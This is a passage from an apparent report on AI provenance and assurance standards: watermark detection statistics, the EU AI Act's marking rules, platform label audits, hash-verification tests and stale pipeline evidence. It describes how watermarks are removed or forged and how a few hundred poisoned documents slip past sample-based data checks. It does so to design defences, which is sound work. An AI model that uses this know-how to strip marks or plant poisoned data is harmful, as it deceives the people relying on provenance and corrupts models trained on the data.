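Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is one half, a 200-token text written by a person should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. For *z* to exceed 4, at least 129 tokens must be green. *LLM Output Watermarking and AI Content Provenance*, an engineering guide, gives the chance of this in unwatermarked text as about 3 in 100,000.

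The formula also implies that a longer text can undergo more editing before its watermark becomes undetectable. Suppose 150 of the 200 tokens in a generated letter are green, so *z* is 7.1. If an editor then replaces half of the words, about 125 green tokens remain and *z* falls to 3.5, below the threshold. An 800-token letter with the same initial share of green tokens would still have a *z* of about 7.1 after half of its words were replaced.

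Anthropic's watermark for Claude is based on SynthID-Text, a Google method that does not favour a fixed list of words. As Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* explains, if "huge" has a 70% chance of being the next word, the key still selects it about 70% of the time. The detector checks whether many such choices agree with the key. Android Authority reports that the mark is weaker in factual passages, where the model has less choice. For example, only "Mathematica" is correct after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". The mark may also be weaker in the insurer's letters, which quote policy terms and amounts.

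To mark an image, one neural network typically makes tiny changes across the whole picture and another learns to recognise them. Because the pattern is spread out, part of it can survive cropping or compression.

### Removal, forgery, privacy and plain text

| | Content credential | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Easy, since a screenshot or file conversion can drop it | Harder, but heavy rewriting or translation can do it |
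| Forgery | Takes a trusted signing key, or a signing camera pointed at a screen | Possible for someone who learns the pattern or gets a model to edit human work |
| Small unrecorded edit | Breaks the hash | Usually leaves the mark detectable |
| Privacy | Metadata may reveal a person, place or device | Little is stored, but checking may mean uploading the content |
| Plain text | Has nowhere to store it | Works on longer passages |
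| Who can check | Anyone with suitable software | Usually only someone with access to the key or a detector |

A watermark gives weaker evidence of origin than a signed credential, and almost no evidence that the content is unaltered. If a customer changed "€500" to "€5,000" in a watermarked letter from the insurer's assistant, a detector would still find the mark, and the customer could claim that the assistant wrote the higher figure.

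Text watermarks can also be forged. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich spent less than $50 on queries to learn how to imitate or remove the marks of several watermarking methods, with an average success rate above 80%. An easier way to get a mark onto somebody else's work is to have the model process it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could produce marked documents. Anthropic says that when Claude proofreads a text, only the corrections have the mark.

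WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, objected that the second draft of the EU's code of practice acknowledged the privacy risk of watermarks and logs but not of signed metadata, the most widely used method. The final code tells companies that add extra metadata to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks for it, and to follow data protection law when they include it.

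A W3C community group has drafted a simpler option for web pages, an HTML attribute that lets an author declare how much AI was involved in part of a page. The attribute has no signature or hash, so a site owner could label generated text as human-written and no program could detect the false label. Crawlers could still use the attribute to sort pages whose publishers label them honestly.

### What audits and tests have found

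The publication Indicator has twice checked whether social media platforms label AI content. In autumn 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. About a third of them (169) were correctly labelled. For the second check, reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

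These audits counted the labels that users saw, so they don't measure how often platforms preserve credentials. Adobe's Andy Parsons, who helped to develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. In other cases there was no credential to preserve. Meta's generator used a different metadata field, which is maintained by the news industry body IPTC. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognised this field in some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. To measure preservation, a tester would have to upload files with valid credentials, download them and validate the copies.

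Providers' own detectors have gaps too. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies and ran 243 tests for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland had people thoroughly rewrite text that carried a green-list watermark. The detector could still find the mark, but at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 it needed 800 tokens on average, which is longer than many of the insurer's letters. TechRepublic's *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content* reports that, according to Anthropic, substantial rewriting or translation can make Claude's mark difficult or impossible to detect.

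In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman wrote on 20 November 2026 that most people had no way to check text for Claude's mark. The false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 is calculated by assuming that tokens are independent. But insurance letters repeat stock phrases, and a phrase that happens to be green may count every time it recurs, so a tester should measure the rate on real letters.

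### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Systems already on the market or in service by 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers must also design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Deployers, who use a system professionally, must tell people that they are being exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky,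 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, explain how it interprets the Article. Under them, marking is not required for grammar correction, translation, very short text, source code or messages that only machines read, but is required for summaries and for rewriting that changes style or meaning. Nobody has to retroactively mark output generated before 2 August 2026.

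The insurer is probably a provider under these guidelines, because it adapted a model and put the system into service under its own name. The exemption for internal technical documents doesn't cover letters to customers. A claims handler's review doesn't remove the duty to mark the letters either, because the exception for reviewed text applies only to a deployer's duty to disclose.

The accompanying code of practice is voluntary. A company that signs it can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others have to justify their own methods. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the providers' section, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The final text, published on 10 June as Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, asks for the following:

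- Images, audio, video and text in containers such as PDFs generally need both signed metadata and a watermark.
- Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. The code specifically requires a watermark above 200 tokens.
- Providers must offer a detector, normally free of charge, but may limit access to plain-text detection to verified experts such as journalists and researchers.
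- Detectors from different providers must work together to some extent by 2 February 2027.

The code does not name C2PA, although IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata.

The code also requires marks to withstand screenshots, paraphrasing and repeated translation, but only as far as technically feasible, and it sets no maximum error rate. A provider whose watermark disappears in translation could therefore argue that it had done everything feasible. The code usefully requires that users be able to download a signed detection result with a hash of the content and a timestamp. The insurer could keep this result in a claim file as evidence of what the detector found.

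### What a missing mark shows

A missing mark is weak evidence that a person made something. The generator may not have added one, someone may have removed it, or the content may predate August 2026. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can also switch off the watermark. Let *s* be the share of documents that are generated and *m* the share of those that still have a detectable mark. Ignoring false positives, the chance that an unmarked document is generated is:

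*s*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *sm*)

If 30% of documents are generated and 40% of those have a detectable mark, a document without a mark has about a 20% chance of being generated, compared with 30% before checking. If 90% of generated documents had a mark, the chance would be about 4%. As marking improves, a missing mark will therefore become stronger evidence that content was not generated, but only for types of content that companies have to mark. Source code is exempt, so a missing mark on a program will still be almost no evidence that a person wrote it.

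A mark shows that a particular tool probably produced or processed the content, but not that the content is false or that no person wrote it.

### Using marks when collecting data

Article 50 does not require data collectors to look for marks, because they neither provide nor deploy the system that made the content. They have good reasons to look anyway. The insurer could use a rule like this one:

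| Result of the check | For training data | For evidence in a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential from a trusted camera | Record the camera as the source | Supports the photo, but the scene may be staged |
| Credential or watermark indicates AI use | Label it "generated or AI-edited", limit its share and keep it out of test sets | Ask for the original or inspect the car |
| Credential doesn't match the file | Hold it for review | Ask the sender what changed |
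| No mark | Label it "unknown" | Carry out the usual checks |

Deleting everything with a mark would be a mistake. A garage owner who writes poor German might use a model to translate an honest report, and deleting such reports would leave fewer claims from immigrants' businesses in the training data. Generated examples can also be useful, as long as the provenance record identifies them.

The collecting program should check each file before it resizes pictures or extracts text, because those steps often destroy metadata. It should record the result, the detector's version and the date, so that staff can repeat the check when better detectors appear. For personal documents, the insurer should prefer a detector that runs on its own computers. The code limits what online detectors may keep, but using one may still involve sending a customer's file to another company.

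Checking watermarks across a large web crawl is not yet practical. If each of the 95 providers had its own detector, a collector with a billion documents would need 95 billion checks. One of the code's options for February 2027 could solve this: a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. Until signposts are common, a collector can read credentials on every file and limit watermark checks to samples and to sources it has reason to doubt.

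## Writing requirements that can be tested and assessing conformance

Because the EU's code of practice sets no maximum error rate for watermarks, two assessors could test the same watermark and reach opposite verdicts. A provision is testable if competent assessors who see the same evidence will almost always agree on whether an organisation has met it. To achieve this, the drafter has to settle seven points, applied here to the insurer's approved training file:

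| Element | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What does the provision protect? | The training file that the head of claims approved |
| Role | Who has the duty? | The Developer |
| Evidence | What does the assessor look at? | The signed approval and the training program's log |
| Check | What does someone compare with what? | The file's current Merkle root with the approved one |
| Threshold | What counts as a pass? | An exact match |
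| Trigger | When does the check happen again? | At the start of every run and after every restart |
| Action on failure | What happens next? | The program stops and staff restore the last good copy |

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets similar criteria for requirements that software checks automatically. Each requirement has to be clear, measurable and traceable to a risk, with a stated frequency. The organisation has to justify any pass mark by the system's intended use, state how long it keeps the evidence, and describe the uncertainty of its measurements. Uncertainty matters much more for a tool that detects poisoned data than for a hash comparison, which gives the same answer every time.

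### What provision 5.2.4-1.2 leaves open

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 of EN 304 223 requires developers to release hashes of their model components. It specifies three of the seven points: the role (the Developer), the asset (components made available to others) and the evidence (the hashes). It does not specify a check, threshold, trigger or action on failure.

Even the settled points are imprecise. The standard does not define "model components", so a developer could hash the weights and leave out the settings file. It also does not specify a hash function, so a developer could use MD5, an old function for which researchers can easily make two different files with the same hash.

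The UK government's implementation guide, by Sotiropoulos, shows how the duty might apply in four scenarios. A company that sells a fraud detection model gives its clients the hashes. A large provider keeps hashes internally and supplies them only when another company hosts its model. A small developer of an open model publishes SHA-256 hashes on model-sharing sites, its own website and its code repository. The guide marks the duty "not applicable" for a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's API. Publishing hashes in several places improves on the provision, because a forger would have to change every copy, but the guide's examples are optional.

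HITRUST, a US body that writes security requirements and certifies organisations against them, requires organisations to check the hashes or signatures of downloaded models, software packages, datasets and language model tools before use. ETSI does not require this check. Neither specifies where the reference hash must come from.

### A stronger version and a test for it

A fuller provision could combine both duties and add the missing route:

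1. For each model version it makes available, the Developer shall sign a manifest with the model's name, its version number and a hash of every file needed to run it, using algorithms listed in an annex.
2. The Developer shall publish its signing identity through at least one channel that the account distributing the model cannot change.
3. The System Operator shall obtain the identity through that channel. Its software shall verify the signature and every hash on download and each time it loads the model.
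4. The software shall accept the model only if the signature is valid, every file matches, there are no unlisted files and the version number is not lower than the highest already accepted.
5. If a check fails or the software cannot complete it, the software shall refuse to load the model and shall alert a named person. The System Operator shall tell the Developer within two working days.
6. The System Operator shall log every result and keep the log for two years.
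7. If the Developer provides no signature, the System Operator may inspect and sign its own copy, but shall record that the model's origin is unverified.

The last item keeps unsigned open models usable without treating their origin as known. The two-day and two-year periods are suggestions, and a committee might choose others.

To assess a System Operator, the assessor first gets the Developer's signing identity independently and compares it with the one in the operator's settings. The assessor then chooses a server, has staff copy its loading software to a test machine, and tries eight cases:

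| Model offered to the software | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Genuine current version | Loads |
| One byte of the weights changed | Refused |
| Settings file changed | Refused |
| Extra script added to the folder | Refused |
| Altered files signed with the assessor's own key | Refused |
| Genuine but older version | Refused |
| Signature removed | Refused |
| Genuine version, but no signing identity in the settings | Refused |

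The operator passes only if all eight results are as expected and appear in the log. The first case is needed because software that refused everything would pass the other seven. The last case would have detected the fault in Spoczynski and Melara's sample code, which reported a model as verified when nobody had supplied any keys. An assessor could finish the test in an afternoon, and a second assessor should get the same results.

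### What numerical thresholds detect and miss

Many provisions have no numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to check whether controls exist for data handling, model access and the integrity of updates. A company with one weak control of each kind could pass this check. The UK guide gives some numbers, such as 48 hours to fix a critical vulnerability and 14 days for a moderate one, but only as examples. In that guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

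China's TC260-003 sets numerical thresholds that an assessor can test. Reviewers must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Providers must also check at least 10% of the data with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass. No more than 5% of the content in a source may be unlawful or harmful. Assessors should now take the figures from GB/T 45654, which succeeded TC260-003.

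A sample of 4,000 items gives a good estimate of how common unacceptable material is. The 96% pass mark allows up to 160 unacceptable items. If 3% of a dataset is unacceptable, reviewers will find about 120 such items and the dataset will almost certainly pass. At 5%, they will find about 200, and the chance of a pass is about 0.2%. These estimates assume that reviewers recognise every unacceptable item.

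The same test is almost useless against targeted poisoning. If an attacker plants 250 documents, the number that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, among 100 million, the sample has about a 1% chance of containing any of them. Even if a reviewer recognised one, the dataset could have 159 other failures and still pass. The automated check would cover about 25 of the planted documents, but it tolerates failures in up to 2% of the items it examines. A standard that sets a pass rate for ordinary errors therefore needs a separate rule that a single confirmed planted record triggers an investigation of its source.

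A threshold means little without a sample size. In an example in TS 104 008, a company's support assistant is allowed to leak personal data in no more than 0.5% of its outputs and log entries. The sample report gives a measured rate of 0.3% and a pass, but not the number of items examined. If the company found three leaks in 1,000 items, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%. With 30 leaks in 10,000 items, it would probably be no higher than 0.43%. The measured rate also depends on how accurately the scanner detects leaks. ETSI explains that false alarms make a limit of zero impractical. Missed leaks also distort the result, since a scanner that missed half of them would report 0.3% when the true rate was 0.6%, which is above the limit.

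The other example in TS 104 008 concerns data drift in a sales forecasting system. It uses the population stability index, which divides the data into groups and compares each group's share in training (*q*) with its share in live use (*p*):

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

The system fails if the index exceeds 0.20. If the insurer's training claims were half motor and half home, the index would exceed 0.20 only once motor claims made up about 72% of live claims. A hundred poisoned records among 100,000 would barely change the index.

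The example report gives an index of 0.27 and a plan to retrain the model on recent data. Retraining is sensible if customers have changed their habits, but if an attacker or a unit fault caused the change in the data, it would train the model on bad data. The action on failure should begin with finding the cause.

### Four levels of evidence

A single rule for every system would be too weak for some and too expensive for others. A standard could instead define four levels and let laws, contracts or risk assessments choose among them:

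| Level | Evidence | Who or what the assessor has to trust | Suitable use at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documented | Provenance records, logs and procedures | The organisation that wrote them | A tool that searches office manuals |
| 2. Signed | Signed datasets, models and build records, checked before use | The signers and their key security | The claims assistant on the insurer's own servers |
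| 3. Attested | Hardware-signed evidence of the software, settings and model | The chip manufacturer and the server's physical security | The claims assistant on a hosting company's servers |
| 4. Proved | A zero-knowledge proof, or an exact re-run by an assessor | The proof system or the assessor | A small model that prices life cover |

The choice of level should depend on how much harm an error could do, whether somebody would notice it in time, and whether the party doing the work would gain by cheating. The same claims assistant goes from level 2 to level 3 when it moves to a hosting company, because the company would have a motive to cheat. For an unusually large claim, the insurer could also apply level 4 to that one decision by recomputing the answer.

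Pricing individual life cover is high-risk under the AI Act, and some insurers use simple statistical models for it. The complete training proof mentioned earlier, for a small logistic regression, took ten minutes, so level 4 may be practical for some of the insurer's most sensitive decisions.

An organisation should claim a level for a specific property of a specific asset. The claim "our system is level 3" could mean that hardware attests the serving program while nobody has signed the training data. A proof that a model was trained as claimed would be level 4 even if the invoices it was trained on were false.

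### When old evidence still counts

Assessments take time, so organisations reuse earlier results when they believe nothing relevant has changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often that belief is wrong. In October 2026 they collected 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides a machine learning project into stages such as data preparation, training and evaluation. Developers list what each stage depends on, and DVC re-runs a stage only if a listed dependency or the stage's definition has changed.

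The researchers replayed 38,083 commits, or saved changes, and worked out which code and settings each stage actually used. DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs. In 3.3% of commits, however, it reused a result even though unlisted code or settings behind that result had changed. This happened at least once in 218 projects, or 31%. The researchers examined 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36. In 14, the change had plausibly altered the result. They estimate that about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was wrong in this way.

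Among the stages that DVC reused, evaluation stages were stale most often, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. This is a problem for assessors because organisations often show them evaluation results.

One of the projects was the model that Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes for property tax. In January 2024 its developers changed one line in the script that calculates how fairly the model values different homes. They had not listed the script as a dependency, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The replay found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the developers added the scripts to the list, and none in the 141 commits after that.

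Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate, a program that decides whether the evidence is good enough to release a model. They tested it on nine kinds of faulty or manipulated evidence, such as results for an older dataset or a team's approval of its own work. A simple gate that accepted the pipeline's own choice of tests stopped one of the nine, and a gate that mainly checked signatures stopped three. Their gate, which also checked who had signed each result and which files, rules and deployment the signature covered, stopped eight. All three gates missed the remaining case, a missing dependency, because every record looked valid.

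The best remedy was to have a program find the dependencies:

| Rule for repeating a stage | Stages re-run | Commits with stale results | Same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' own list | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| List plus all imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| List, imported code and software environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Re-run everything after any change to an unlisted file | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

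Random re-runs were a poor substitute. Repeating 10% of reused stages and adding each missing dependency this exposed reduced the number of commits with stale results by at most 22%.

Many public DVC projects are coursework or hobbies, so the rates may differ in companies. The method also misses some kinds of dependency, so the true rate of stale reuse in these projects is probably higher. There is little direct confirmation. When the researchers tried to re-run 40 flagged stages, only three gave usable comparisons, and the output had changed in one of them. Most of the others failed for reasons such as missing files or software.

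A standard should tie each test result to hashes of the data, code, settings and software environment used to produce it. Any change to these should trigger a new test. A program should generate the list of code files to hash.

Fresh evidence can still support the wrong claim. Koch argued in September 2026 that a valid attestation or bill of materials does not by itself show that a system meets a requirement. Evidence may be present but incomplete, complete but irrelevant to the claim, or relevant but produced for another version. Koch's answer is to decide in advance which properties each source of evidence can establish. For a claim *c*, the passing evidence is sufficient only if:

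Req(*c*) ⊆ ⋃ (properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*)))

Req(*c*) is the set of properties that must be established to support claim *c*. Each piece of evidence *e* counts only for properties in Cap, the set its source is qualified to establish. If any evidence for a claim shows a failure or error, passing results from other evidence cannot override it.

Suppose the insurer claims that its new adapter is fit to draft storm letters. It needs to show where the adapter came from, what data trained it, how accurately it handles test claims and who approved it. A signed build record can establish where the adapter came from and perhaps what data trained it. An assessor who accepted the record as proof of the whole claim would not have checked the adapter's accuracy or who approved it.

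Koch's paper presents a design but does not claim that it has worked better in production. It recommends wider re-checking of high-risk systems when the list of dependencies is incomplete. Figures from Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest that this could add considerable work, since re-running everything after an unexplained change took more than twice as many stage runs as using automatic dependency lists that covered the software environment, with the same rate of stale results.

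### Routes to an assessment

EN 304 223 refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. In January 2026, after ETSI had published the standard, WiredGov, a British public-sector news service, described the companion document as still in development. The UK guide omits methods of verifying conformity because standards bodies usually cover them in a separate document. Without an agreed set of tests, a certificate for EN 304 223 depends heavily on how the assessor interprets its provisions.

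Assessors can interpret even a "shall" provision differently. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. The UK guide suggests that a company building a chatbot either consult the model provider's evaluations or run its own. A company that had only read the provider's report would therefore pass if the assessor followed the guide, but not if the assessor followed the provision's wording.

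TS 104 008 offers a general method for continuous assessment. ETSI (2026) presented it as a response to AI systems that change too often for occasional audits. The organisation first compiles the requirements that apply to its system, then turns them into metrics with thresholds in a machine-readable file. Software collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. It does this whenever the organisation deploys a new model, at planned intervals, and after events such as a sharp fall in performance.

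The provider can assess itself, give the results to an outside assessor, or use them to obtain a certificate. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that a certification body's software could renew or revoke as new evidence arrives. The specification also lets one company's assessment draw on a supplier's results, which would suit the insurer and its hosting company.

In all these arrangements, the provider's own system produces the evidence. A dishonest hosting company could connect the measuring software to a well-run server and send customers' requests to a different one. ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of the evidence, but liability helps only if somebody discovers the deception. An outside assessor should therefore add a few tests that the provider cannot predict. ETSI notes that the AI Act does not explicitly require continuous assessment, but ETSI expects future harmonised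 standards to require it.

Clause 11 of the CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282 deals with testing. Its subclauses cover events that trigger a test, resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and attempts by teams of testers to break the system. The part on adversarial inputs has a separate heading for what the tester assumes an attacker knows, which is welcome because attacks work much better when the attacker has a copy of the defender's filter. The acceptance criteria at the end of the clause share a single page with other material, which leaves little room for a separate pass mark for each attack. If they stay that short, assessors may have to judge thresholds that each provider has chosen for itself.

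HITRUST already issues certificates for AI security. Its scheme has up to 44 requirements covering 13 threats, and organisations take it together with one of HITRUST's general security assessments. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the assessment. HITRUST certifies deployed systems but not software that nobody has deployed yet, so the insurer could seek a certificate for its claims assistant, but the company that trained the adapter could not get one for the adapter.

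The scheme excludes organisations that use AI but have no AI system of their own. In one of HITRUST's examples, staff at a job site paste applicants' CVs into another company's chatbot by hand. The site can't obtain a certificate, even though employment is one of the AI Act's high-risk fields.

An organisation can also inherit results from its suppliers. HITRUST's *Shared responsibility for… AI?* explains that training takes place before deployment and that AI platforms enforce several other controls, so customers often cannot test these controls themselves. HITRUST allows full inheritance of its requirement to check hashes. This is reasonable if the supplier also runs the model, but if the insurer downloads the model to its own servers, the supplier's check cannot reveal later changes to the insurer's copy.

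A technical standard normally does not specify who assesses conformance. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* refers drafting committees to the neutrality principle, which says that a standard should work equally well for the maker, the buyer and an independent body. Laws or certification schemes then decide which of them does the assessment. The eight-case test above meets this condition because any of them could run it.

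### Objections to standardising now

The most common complaint about security standards is that they produce paperwork, and it is partly justified here. Two of the five aspects of each requirement that HITRUST's assessors look at are whether a policy and a procedure exist. Signed records can also be of little use, since the gate that mainly checked signatures in the gate experiments let through six of the nine faults. This evidence is a stronger argument against requirements that an organisation can meet with documents alone than against a provision tested by giving the software an altered model to see whether it loads.

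The cost of conformance is a harder problem. An organisation that adopts TS 104 008 must have monitoring infrastructure, an AI training programme for staff, and expertise in both AI and auditing. Two volunteers who give away a model could not meet those conditions, and requiring them to might stop them from publishing. ETSI acknowledges in EN 304 223 that some duties are less applicable to open-source models, but does not say which.

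Under the redrafted provision, the volunteers would be asked only to run a free signing tool and announce their identity. Most of the work falls on the operator, who chose to use the model and usually has more money. If the volunteers do nothing, the operator can still sign its own copy. The release gate took less than half a millisecond to verify nine signed results, so most of the expense lies in producing good evidence and paying assessors. Small operators could share that expense by inheriting a supplier's results, or start at level 1 for uses that can do little harm.

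Early standards can also lock in immature techniques, although the risk is much smaller for hashes and signatures than for poison detectors, watermarks or zero-knowledge proofs. Thresholds can become outdated as well, because developers tune their systems to pass them and attackers learn to stay below them. A standard could give each threshold a review date, after which the committee has to confirm or replace it.

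prEN 18282 allows alternative measures. To keep this allowance from becoming a general exemption, the standard could require any alternative to pass the same test as the technique it replaces. If no test exists yet, the provision should be a recommendation.

Self-assessment may be the most serious weakness, because the AI Act relies on it. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own conformity, with biometric systems the main exception. Requiring an outside assessor for everything would be expensive, and there may not be enough qualified people. Self-assessment is more credible if the provider keeps the raw evidence and publishes its test procedure, so that a customer or regulator can repeat some of the tests without warning. Self-assessment is still too weak where the provider profits from a false result and the customer can't see the work, as with the insurer's hosting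 company. In such cases, the customer or an independent assessor should choose the samples and run the checks.
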